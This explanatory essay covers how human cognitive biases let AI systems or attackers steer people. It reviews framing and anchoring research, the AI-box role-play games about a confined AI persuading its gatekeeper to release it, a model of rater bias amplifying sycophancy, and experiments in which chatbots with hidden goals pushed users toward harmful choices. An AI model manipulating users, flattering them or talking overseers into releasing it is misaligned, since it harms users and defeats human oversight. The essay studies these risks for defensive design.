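# How AI systems can exploit human cognitive biases, and how security design can allow for them

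## Predictable errors in judgement and why they matter for security

A cognitive bias is a systematic, and therefore predictable, error in judgement. Psychologists have studied such biases since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to make small choices on paper. Large language models, the AI systems that answer typed questions in fluent text, have given the subject practical importance. These systems advise people, draft what they read and submit work for their approval, and many of the safeguards around them rely on a person to notice when something is wrong. If that person's judgement fails in known ways, whoever writes the text they are reading can influence how it fails, and the writer may be the AI system.

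A bias is an error that most people make in the same direction. Other errors vary from person to person. If a hundred people guess the length of a bridge, some will guess too high and others too low, and the average may land close to the truth. An attacker can't exploit errors of this kind, because they can't predict which way a given person will miss. They can predict the effect of a bias from a textbook, without knowing anything about the person. Averaging doesn't remove a bias, so a second opinion from someone who has read the same text protects less than one might hope. An attacker also doesn't need a bias to work every time. A change of wording that sways one reader in five is very useful to someone who can send ten thousand messages.

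### The disease problem

In the best-known demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an epidemic expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as lives lost.

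| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% | 78% |

The two rows describe the same pair of programmes. If 200 out of 600 people live, 400 die, and the gambles are equivalent too. Yet the share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these people would have made inconsistent choices if they had seen both versions without noticing that they were equivalent. This is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently.

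In Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. A prospect that yields *x* with probability *p* and *y* with probability *q* has the value π(*p*)*v*(*x*) + π(*q*)*v*(*y*). The function π turns probabilities into decision weights, which are larger than the probabilities when those are small and smaller when they are moderate or high. The function *v* flattens out as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains.

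The flattening of the curve is enough to produce the reversal. To illustrate with values that are not Tversky and Kahneman's, let saving *n* lives be worth √*n* and losing *n* lives be worth −√*n*, and leave the probabilities unchanged. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 about 8.2, so the certain option wins. Losing 400 people for certain is worth −20, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 about −16.3, so the gamble wins. By choosing between "saved", which sets the reference point at 600 deaths, and "die", which sets it at none, a writer determines whether the reader judges the outcomes as gains or losses.

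Neither choice of programme is a mistake taken alone, since both have the same expected toll, but another problem in the same paper led most people into a clear mistake. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions side by side. In the first, 84 per cent preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 per cent chance of $1,000. In the second, 87 per cent preferred a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular choices amount to a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular ones amount to a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. Only 3 per cent picked that pair. When the researchers showed the combined bets to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. So the way someone divides up a decision can leave the person deciding strictly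 worse off, even when every figure is accurate and visible.

Expertise and real money gave little protection against these errors. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal on the disease problem, and a version of the paired bets with real payoffs produced a similar pattern. Tversky and Kahneman described "predictable shifts of preference", and these shifts matter for security because they are predictable.

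### Other biases, and the case of ELIZA

Discussions of AI systems also cover several other biases. Anchoring pulls later estimates towards the first number or suggestion a person sees, even an irrelevant one. Confirmation bias leads people to seek out and believe evidence for what they already think. Deference to authority leads them to give a claim extra weight because of its source's apparent standing. Social proof has the same effect when other people seem to accept the claim. Scarcity makes people value an offer more and scrutinise it less when supply or time appears to be running out. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

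Most of these biases are sensible habits that go wrong in particular conditions. Doctors usually do know more than their patients, and calculators are usually right. The habits lead to errors when a cue is present without the thing it normally indicates. Such cues are easy to fake in writing, where anyone can type a job title, a deadline or a claim that most customers agree.

People also tend to treat a program that talks as though it were a person. The classic case is ELIZA, a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that conversed with people through a remote typewriter (Weizenbaum, 1966). It scanned each sentence for keywords, cut the sentence up around them and fitted the pieces into a stock phrase. A rule for "I am" could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and would have done the same with any other words after "I am".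 Weizenbaum had the program imitate a psychotherapist because people accept a therapist who seems to know nothing about the world. If someone mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the speaker assumes that the request has a purpose. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the speaker, as do the knowledge and reasoning power they credit to the other side.

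Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, was unprepared for how people responded to it. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, quote his accounts of how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that people's sense of intimacy with ELIZA persisted after he explained that it understood nothing. Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect. The evidence from the 1960s is anecdotal, and Berry and Ciston found archive copies suggesting that someone tidied up the famous dialogue before it was published. The accounts show that a person can confide in a program despite knowing how it works, but not how common this is.

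### Which findings have held up

Other laboratories have repeated many published psychology experiments without getting the same results, so security designers need to know which biases are real. Two large projects help to identify them. The first, *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), repeated tests of 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. It reported each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

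The disease problem had an effect size of 0.60, about half the original 1.13, but 86 per cent of the samples showed a significant effect. Anchoring was stronger than its reputation suggests. Across four questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, people who first saw a number that was far too high gave larger estimates than people who first saw one that was far too low, with effect sizes of 1.17 to 2.42. An old finding about survey wording was also very strong (1.96). People are much readier to refuse to "allow" speeches against democracy than to "forbid" them. Attributing a quotation to a liked figure instead of a disliked one had a modest effect of 0.32, which is the nearest the project came to testing deference to authority. Seeing an American flag, which an earlier study had linked to more conservative opinions, had no measurable effect, and neither did a faint picture of banknotes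 behind the questions.

The second project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), was larger and its results were less encouraging. It repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, and only 15 replicated. The median effect size fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15. Another framing problem from the 1981 paper did replicate: 49 per cent of people would travel to another branch of a shop for a discount on a cheap item, against 32 per cent for the same discount on an expensive one (*d* = 0.40). A looser form of anchoring failed to replicate. People in the original study predicted that a phone would make a larger share of its sales at home if it was named P97 rather than P17, but in the replication the name made almost no difference (*d* = 0.04).

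Social priming, the claim that incidental cues change behaviour, has fared worst in replications. In one well-known study, people who had encountered the word "professor" then did better in a trivia quiz. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) gathered 70 close replications of social priming studies in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*. Twelve of the 18 replications with an original author on the team succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did, and the average effect in those 52 was 0.002.

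Defenders can use this record to decide where to look. The framing and anchoring effects that replicated depend on information that people read and use, such as the description of an option or a number offered for comparison. The effects that failed to replicate tended to rely on cues that people barely notice. This literature therefore gives considerable support to the idea that an AI system could influence people by choosing which of two accurate figures to put first, but little to the idea that it could control them through hidden trigger words. Neither project tested confirmation bias, social proof, scarcity or automation bias, so the evidence for those must come from other research.

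### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

An AI system can change someone's mind without doing anything wrong. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion broadly as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion, the benign kind, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they withstand the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices, and nudging changes how the choices are arranged.

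A health official choosing between the two disease programmes could face all of these kinds of influence. An adviser who gives the figures in both wordings and argues for one programme is using rational persuasion. Using only the "saved" wording, knowing how it will sway the official, is manipulation, and inventing a better survival figure is deception. Threatening the official's job would be coercion, and making one programme the default on the form would be a nudge.

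Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as targeting weaknesses in a person's decision-making without the person's awareness. This definition fits framing and anchoring well, but it fits nagging and guilt trips poorly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, the target of a guilt trip usually knows what is happening. Other theories treat manipulation as trickery that leaves a person with a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. Joseph Raz argued that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options unchanged and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

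It is hard to say when framing is manipulative. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and patients are more likely to accept one with a 90 per cent survival rate than one with a 10 per cent fatality rate. Some defenders of nudging conclude that deliberately choosing the helpful wording cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that a man on a crowded underground train cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door. This reply seems right, but it leaves open which deliberate framings are acceptable, and philosophers have reached no consensus on that. For security purposes, it is often enough to apply a rougher test and ask whether the person would have made the same choice after reading the other, equally accurate description.

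The usual definitions also require the manipulator to act deliberately. This is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can directly inspect its intentions, if it has any. Akbulut and colleagues instead measure two observable things. A model's propensity is how often it uses manipulative cues, and its efficacy is how far the exchange changes people's beliefs or actions. The two are measured separately because a model can use manipulative cues often with little effect, or use them rarely and still influence people.

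### A threat model with three routes

Security engineers start from a threat model, a description of who might attack a system, what they want, and how they could attack it. Human bias gives attackers three ways to do so.

The AI system itself may steer a person. It might do so because the company running it has given it a goal the user cannot see, because its training rewarded it for pleasing people, or because it has come to pursue some aim of its own. Safety researchers worry most about the last of these, since the system would then be working against the people who supervise it.

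An attacker may use an AI system to manipulate a person. For example, a fraudster can have a model write convincing messages, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. Akbulut and colleagues exclude such cases from their study, which covers only models that are themselves the manipulator. The two cases overlap in practice, because a model following a dishonest operator's hidden instruction both speaks to the victim and serves as the operator's tool. The distinction is still useful because it affects who can address the problem. A developer can test and retrain its own model, but a criminal can switch to another one, and then the victim or the bank has to provide the protection.

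An attacker may also steer the AI system through biases it shares with people. Language models learn from human writing and may pick up human patterns of error from it. If a model that screens invoices is swayed by an anchor or a false claim of authority, the attacker does not need to fool a person. The person who relies on the model's verdict adopts the error without having read the text that caused it.

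Text is enough for all three. The students of 1981 answered written questionnaires, and the 2014 replications ran in a web browser, where online samples gave much the same results as laboratory ones. People communicated with ELIZA only by typewriter. Framing and anchoring depend on how a reader processes a description, so they do not require a voice or a face, although speech and video might well add to the effect (Akbulut and colleagues tested only text). A system that can only write cannot use physical force, but it can get a payment sent or a server unlocked by persuading a reader who has the power to do it. Text is also the ordinary way to reach a language model, which processes instructions, documents and other people's messages as words, including any that an attacker has written.

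## Theoretical arguments and role-played tests of a text-only AI

One old proposal for handling a dangerous AI is to keep it on sealed hardware and let it exchange text with a few people until they are satisfied that it is safe. On a web page of rules for his AI-Box experiment, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) objected that "humans are not secure". Even if the hardware can't connect itself to a network, the AI's text could influence the people to connect it.

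The argument needs few assumptions. The builders want something from the system, perhaps a medical discovery or evidence that it is harmless. To get it, someone has to read the output and act differently depending on what it says, so the output affects the world through that person. A system that can predict the person's reactions can choose its words to produce a particular one. The safety of a text-only AI is therefore limited by that person's judgement. A guard who ignored all the output would be safe, but the system would then be useless to its builders.

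Yudkowsky went further, claiming that a mind much more capable than a human one could take over a person's mind through a text terminal. This claim doesn't follow from the steps above, and many people found it absurd because the person can always say no.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky offered to test the claim by playing the AI himself. In March 2002 he played against Nathan Russell, who was the gatekeeper, the person with the power to let the AI out. They talked in a private online chat for at least two hours. Yudkowsky had agreed to pay Russell $10 if Russell kept him in the box, but Russell let him out. In July David McFadzean, who stood to win $20, also let him out.

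The only agreed rules for those games were secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky later wrote fuller rules, and said he had followed the AI player's part of them in both games. The AI player may lie and argue in any way, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the fiction. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may be illogical, refuse everything or drop out of character. If the gatekeeper runs a test on the imaginary AI, the AI player supplies the result. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

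The rules also ignore any lesser concession, even one that a real AI could use to escape, so the gatekeeper can win with a result that a security engineer would hardly call a success. *I played as AI in AI Box* describes a game that the AI player lost after two hours and 20 minutes. By then the gatekeeper had given the imaginary AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and constant video from people's phones, and had agreed to a release of tiny robots into the atmosphere.

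Yudkowsky described three more games in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!* People had begun offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He would say only that his method involved no special trick.

Other people took up the game on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky's writing helped establish. Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. For the second game, Tuxedage wrote new rules that stopped the gatekeeper from multitasking or giving the same one-letter reply to everything. Tuxedage then reported two losses as the AI in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. More recently, the user Datawitch described losing as gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

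| AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 | Released |
| Yudkowsky, three later games | Not named in his essay | Offers in the thousands of dollars | One release, two refusals |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not stated | Refused |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | SoundLogic | Not stated | Released |
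| Tuxedage, 2013 | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 if the AI player won | Refused |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | Anonymous | The same | Refused |
| Ra | Datawitch | None | Released |
| Author of *I played as AI in AI Box* | Anonymous | Not stated | Refused |

The players predicted their own games badly. Before playing, Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2 per cent chance of winning, and the anonymous gatekeeper gave less than 1 per cent. Tuxedage estimated the chances at 90 and 85 per cent. Both gatekeepers held out but said that they had come close to giving in. Afterwards they put Tuxedage's chances against an average person at 80 and 90 per cent. Alexei concluded that trying to think of an argument that would persuade him had been a terrible way to estimate whether one existed. Datawitch, who had thought it impossible to lose, gave in after about four hours.

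SoundLogic's report may matter most for security. When SoundLogic was later asked whether they stood by the decision to release the AI, they answered, "After a fair bit of thought, I don't." An AI's influence can wear off within days and still defeat a safeguard if the person can't undo what they did under it.

### What the games can show

The usual complaint is that nobody else can read the transcripts, so readers can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument, grew tired, took a bribe or agreed to pretend. In a July 2002 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky explained that if he published the conversations, people would decide that those words wouldn't have worked on them. That worry is fair, since an AI player would choose different words for a different gatekeeper, but it doesn't help anyone check the result. Datawitch's reason for not publishing was that the conversation contained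 private material and would have gone differently if the players had expected to publish it.

A trusted third party could read the transcript and report only whether the players kept to the rules. Tuxedage's games had a similar check. Another user read the log of the game against SoundLogic and confirmed that it followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for the anonymous gatekeeper's game. Yudkowsky's two expensive losses also make collusion less likely, because someone arranging his results would probably not have chosen to lose those games. None of this shows whether the gatekeepers were really trying.

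There are reasons to doubt that they were. In a reply on the same mailing list, Hal Finney (2002) asked why the gatekeepers had wanted to keep the AI in the box at all, and suggested that they first defend their position in public. Most players came from a small community that already worried about AI, and some may have been content to lose if it made others worry too. In two of Tuxedage's games, the winnings would have gone to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk and supports Yudkowsky, so a gatekeeper who lost would have been donating to a cause they probably liked. Datawitch and Ra lived together, so Ra knew Datawitch better than a stranger would have.

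It is less clear whether the imaginary stakes make the gatekeeper easier or harder to persuade. A real guard would have far more to lose by opening the box, and so should be more reluctant to do it. But as a participant in the LessWrong discussion *AI box role plays* pointed out, a player who only wants to win can disregard every consequence inside the story. A real guard would have to consider those consequences, and would have good reason to open the box if that seemed likely to save lives. Having a human play the AI should make the test easier for the gatekeeper, because any AI worth confining this way would presumably be more capable than Yudkowsky.

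Designers can't use these games to estimate how often a guard would fail. The games have no control group, and the record of them is incomplete. Tuxedage called wins by the AI player "definitely the exception rather than the norm". A commenter on Datawitch's report had won easily as gatekeeper without writing about it, and suspected that other easy winners seldom write about it either. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, three releases in five games would be consistent with a true release rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

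The AI-box games were meant to answer a narrower question. Yudkowsky (2002) said in the message *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that he was addressing people who could not imagine being persuaded by anything an AI might say. One honest counterexample is enough to show that such confidence is unreliable, and the games probably include several. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems about right.

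This still has some practical relevance, although developers connected their models to the internet long ago. One of Datawitch's commenters pointed out that staff at AI companies read a model's output before deciding whether to release it, and that they tend to think nobody could talk them into a wrong decision.

### Selection without intent

A model can come to exploit its readers' biases even if nobody intends it to and the model has no such goal. Suppose a developer has a model write many answers to a question and keeps the one that people rate highest. The ratings depend partly on quality and partly on whatever else sways the raters, such as a confident tone, so the winning answer will probably be both good and unusually confident.

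The size of this effect can be calculated in a simple case. Let each answer's rating be *R* = *V* + *B*, where *V* is its true value and *B* is the amount by which the raters' bias raises or lowers the rating. Let *V* and *B* be independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Variances of independent quantities add, so *R* has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.118. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best-rated of 1,000 answers therefore has an expected rating of 3.24 × 1.118, or about 3.62.

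Part of that rating is value and part is bias. If the two are independent and normally distributed, a high score divides between them in proportion to their variances (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). Value has 1/1.25 of the variance, or 80 per cent, so the chosen answer has an expected value of about 2.90. The other 0.72 is bias, which is 1.45 standard deviations of *B* and more than about 93 per cent of the answers contain.

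*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the correlation between a measure and its goal as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. In this example ε is 0.5, so the correlation is 0.89. A developer who checked these ratings against the truth would be pleased with them, but would still end up choosing answers that exploit the raters' bias.

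Raters become worse judges when the work gets too long or too difficult to check. We can model this as a rating of *aV* + *B*, where *a* falls from 1 to 0 as raters lose the ability to detect value. With 1,000 answers, the results are as follows.

| Sensitivity to value, *a* | Correlation of rating with value | Expected value of chosen answer | Expected bias | Bias in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
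| 1 | 0.89 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.29 | 1.15 | 2.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 2.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.59 | 3.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.62 | 3.24 |

When *a* is 0.25, the chosen answer has half the value and twice the bias of the one in the first row. In the last row, the developer selects purely for what sways the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, in which case checking whether they agree with one another won't reveal it.

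The model is too simple in several ways, and mostly too optimistic. In the model, the selected answer is never worse than an average one, however poor the raters are. Gao and colleagues found that heavy optimisation can first raise true quality and then lower it, so real ratings must break some of the model's assumptions.

Independence is one of them. An unwelcome truth can make an answer more valuable but lower its rating, which makes *V* and *B* negatively correlated. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that for normal variables, selection still improves the true goal as long as the goal varies more than the error. If the error varies more, selection can do harm. For instance, if *B* has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with *V*, the best-rated of 1,000 answers has an expected value of −1.15, well below that of an answer picked at random.

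The bell curve may also be inaccurate far from the average, where the selected answers lie. *Embedded Agency* (2019) separates the ordinary loss caused by an imperfect measure from a sharper failure, in which a measure that worked on typical cases breaks down on extreme ones, often with little warning. If a few answers have an enormous effect on raters, those answers will be selected, whatever their value.

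Training on human approval changes which answers the model tends to write, rather than just choosing from a fixed set. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this without assuming normal distributions. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here *r* is the score from a model of the human ratings, and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. They prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with *e*^(β*r*) among the original model's answers.

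Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 per cent of a model's answers endorse a user's false belief, and that each scores one point higher than every other answer. Training with β = 1 raises their share to 23 per cent, and β = 3 raises it to 69 per cent. Shapira and colleagues also note that the effect almost vanishes when the original model hardly ever endorses the belief, because this kind of training amplifies an existing tendency and can't create one. Experiments are needed to show whether sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, actually grows in training.

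### Biases in designers and overseers

The people who judge whether these arguments matter have biases too. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) applied the psychology of judgement to experts who assess catastrophic risks. He was writing about risk assessors in general, but people who design or oversee AI systems make the same sort of assessment. He borrowed the term "trusted system" from computer security, where it means a system that can cause a failure if it doesn't deserve trust. Anyone who relies on a safety assessment trusts the people who wrote it in this sense, and has to trust, for example, that they didn't search slightly harder for mistakes in calculations that gave results they didn't want.

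Yudkowsky's examples suggest that expertise is weak protection. Seven internationally known engineers estimated the height at which an embankment would fail, each giving a range that should have had a 50 per cent chance of containing it, and none of the ranges did. In one study, doctors judged some patients with coughs about 88 per cent likely to have pneumonia, but fewer than 20 per cent of those patients had it. Training helped only partly. When people were asked for ranges that should miss the true value 2 per cent of the time, their ranges missed it 34 per cent of the time before training and 19 per cent after.

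He also argued that high stakes don't make people reason better, because they aren't making these errors on purpose and don't know how to avoid them. This weakens the hope that a real gatekeeper would do better than a player because more was at risk. Real stakes might well make someone more determined to refuse, but they wouldn't help the person tell a sound safety argument from a flawed one. Adding people doesn't necessarily help either. In one experiment, 75 per cent of people who were alone when smoke entered the room reported it, but only 10 per cent did so when two others in the room deliberately ignored it.

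In the essay, Yudkowsky describes some of his own mistakes. He had once expected more benefit from AI than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it. He had also given a 90 per cent chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, a statement he later called "complete gibberish". He warned that learning about biases can make people worse at reasoning if they look for them only in their opponents. None of his evidence came from people supervising AI systems, and he acknowledged that nobody had yet done experiments on how people think about existential risks. The essay gives reasons to test overseers, but its evidence can't show how badly they would do.

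### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Yudkowsky's strong claim holds only if text keeps getting more persuasive as its author gets more capable. Sceptics think its persuasiveness levels off. A commenter on Tuxedage's report gave the example of a two-year-old who dislikes you and refuses to eat vegetables, even though you are far more intelligent. A commenter on Datawitch's report compared the game to prison, where inmates talk to guards every day and very rarely talk their way out. Another offered to play gatekeeper and stake $10,000 against a challenger's $1,000, a bet that anyone with better than about a one-in-eleven chance of winning should accept. One reader considered it but declined, expecting to lose.

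More generally, words have an effect only through the listener, and for any listener and request, some message must be the most effective. Once a speaker has found it, more intelligence adds nothing. The selection model suggests that progress toward that limit may also be slow. Choosing the best of a million messages instead of the best of a thousand raises the expected maximum from 3.24 standard deviations above the mean to 4.86, a 50% gain from a thousand times as many messages. This probably understates what a capable speaker could do, because such a speaker would learn from each reply instead of drawing messages at random.

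So a ceiling must exist, but we can infer little from that about how high it is. Human fraudsters already talk people out of their savings. A machine no better than the best of them would be a serious problem if it could hold thousands of conversations at once. Even if each conversation had only a 1 per cent chance of ending in a release, and the chances were independent, 100 conversations would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one release.

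The stubborn child is also a poor model for a reviewer, who must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. A reviewer can't refuse everything, as a child can, because they have to approve good work, so the system only needs to make bad work look good. Prisons use locked doors, cameras and other staff so that persuading one guard is seldom enough. Experiments can measure how persuasive today's models are, but none has tested a speaker far more capable than any human. The sceptics are probably right about a determined person who only has to refuse a single request, but most people who supervise AI systems have a harder job.

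## Experiments in which an AI covertly steers people's choices

Researchers can measure how well a chatbot steers people by giving it a hidden goal and recording what its users choose. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 did this, and in each the hidden goal changed many people's choices. The results are less clear about whether the chatbots manipulated people by bypassing their reasoning or simply argued well for one side.

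### Shopping and emotional problems

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people each discuss three everyday problems with a chatbot. For 116 of them, the problems were buying a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and clothes from an online shop. The other 117 discussed low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Every problem belonged to an imaginary user and came with four options, one that suited this user best and three that would do some harm. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that went over budget, and one that looked cheap but committed the buyer to further payments. The harmful responses to an emotional problem were avoiding it, venting, and blaming oneself.

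Participants rated each option out of ten, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. Every chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with one of three sets of instructions. The neutral agent tried to help the user. The manipulative agent had a secret target, one of the harmful options. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The strategy-equipped agent had the same target and scoring, plus a list of 11 manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

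| Change in the user's top-rated option | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Strategy-equipped agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shopping: towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different shopping figures, 62.3 per cent for the manipulative agent and 35.8 per cent for the neutral one. The table follows the detailed results.)

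A shift towards a harmful option could be a move away from the best option or a swap between two harmful ones, so not everyone in the 61.4 per cent gave up a good choice. Measured the same way, the rate was still higher with the manipulative agent than with the neutral one, by 33 percentage points in shopping and about 30 in emotional problems. Some users of the neutral agent also ended up worse off, which Sabour and colleagues attribute to possible biases in the model. Nobody in the experiment rated the options twice without a chatbot conversation in between, so some of these users might have changed their ratings anyway.

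The list of tactics made no measurable difference. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm, but their plain manipulative agent also had the participant's personality scores and was told to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply. GPT-4o's training text must have contained plenty of sales talk and emotional pressure too, so a list of well-known techniques probably added little to what the model could already do.

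The tactics may also have made the agent's manipulation easier to notice. In their written feedback, 28.9 per cent of shoppers who used the strategy-equipped agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 per cent of those who used the plain manipulative agent and none of those who used the neutral one. Only 38 people used each manipulative agent, so the difference between those two groups could be due to chance.

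Small numbers also limit the main comparison. Each manipulative agent took part in 114 shopping decisions. A rough 95 per cent interval for the tactics' effect on harmful shifts runs from a decrease of 14 percentage points to an increase of 11, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because each person made three of the decisions. The experiment shows that the tactics didn't have a large added effect when the agent was already well prepared to manipulate, but it can't show that technique is unimportant.

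Most users didn't notice anything wrong. Among shoppers, 86.8 per cent called the plain manipulative agent helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral agent. But the researchers didn't ask directly about hidden motives, so some people may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

Sabour and colleagues also looked for characteristics that made people more susceptible. Shoppers with lower self-esteem tended to make worse choices, and people with a stronger sense of social obligation tended to handle the emotional problems better. But these were the only two significant results from 54 tests, covering 27 characteristics in each of the two domains, and chance alone would be expected to produce two or three at the usual significance threshold. Designers can therefore learn little from the experiment about whom to protect.

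### Policy, finance and health in three countries

The Google DeepMind study of March 2026 was more than 40 times as large. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with a total of 10,101 people, testing the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

All participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal of national interest, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. In finance, they indicated how they would split an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky. In health, they rated their preference between two fictional supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects or risks.

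About two-thirds of the participants then talked to Gemini for at least five turns. In what Akbulut and colleagues call explicit steering, they gave the model a covert goal, such as winning the person's support for the policy, and told it to use particular manipulative cues. In non-explicit steering, they gave it a covert goal without telling it to use the cues, and instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

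The remaining third, the control group, read six on-screen flip cards that were also one-sided. Someone in the health experiment might see three favourable reviews of one supplement and three critical reviews of the other. The comparison therefore measures how much more a biased conversation influences people than biased written material does.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if the model or the cards supported the side a person already leaned towards and the person moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. They counted a belief as flipped if the model or the cards opposed the person's view and the person crossed the midpoint.

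They also asked for actions that cost nothing, such as signing a petition or agreeing to see an adviser, and for actions that drew on the participant's bonus. Participants could donate some of it to a campaign group (from $3 in the US), stake an extra dollar on the investment strategy they had chosen, or give up part of it for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups and the trial were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards.

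The results come as odds ratios. In the finance experiments, among people who initially disagreed with the side they were about to hear, 153 of those who read the cards flipped and 282 didn't, so the odds of flipping were 153/282, or 0.54. Under explicit steering, 327 flipped and 175 didn't, which gives odds of 1.87. The ratio of the two, before rounding, is 3.44. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. The odds ratio exaggerates the difference in probability, which here was 65 per cent under explicit steering against 35 per cent with the cards, so the table gives percentages first and odds ratios in brackets. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the flip cards.

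| Outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39†) | 56% (1.46†) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83†) | 49% (2.10†) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25†) | 40% (1.34†) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53†) | 49% (4.76†) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05†) | 65% (3.44†) |
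| Finance: agreed to see adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38†) | 62% (1.52†) |
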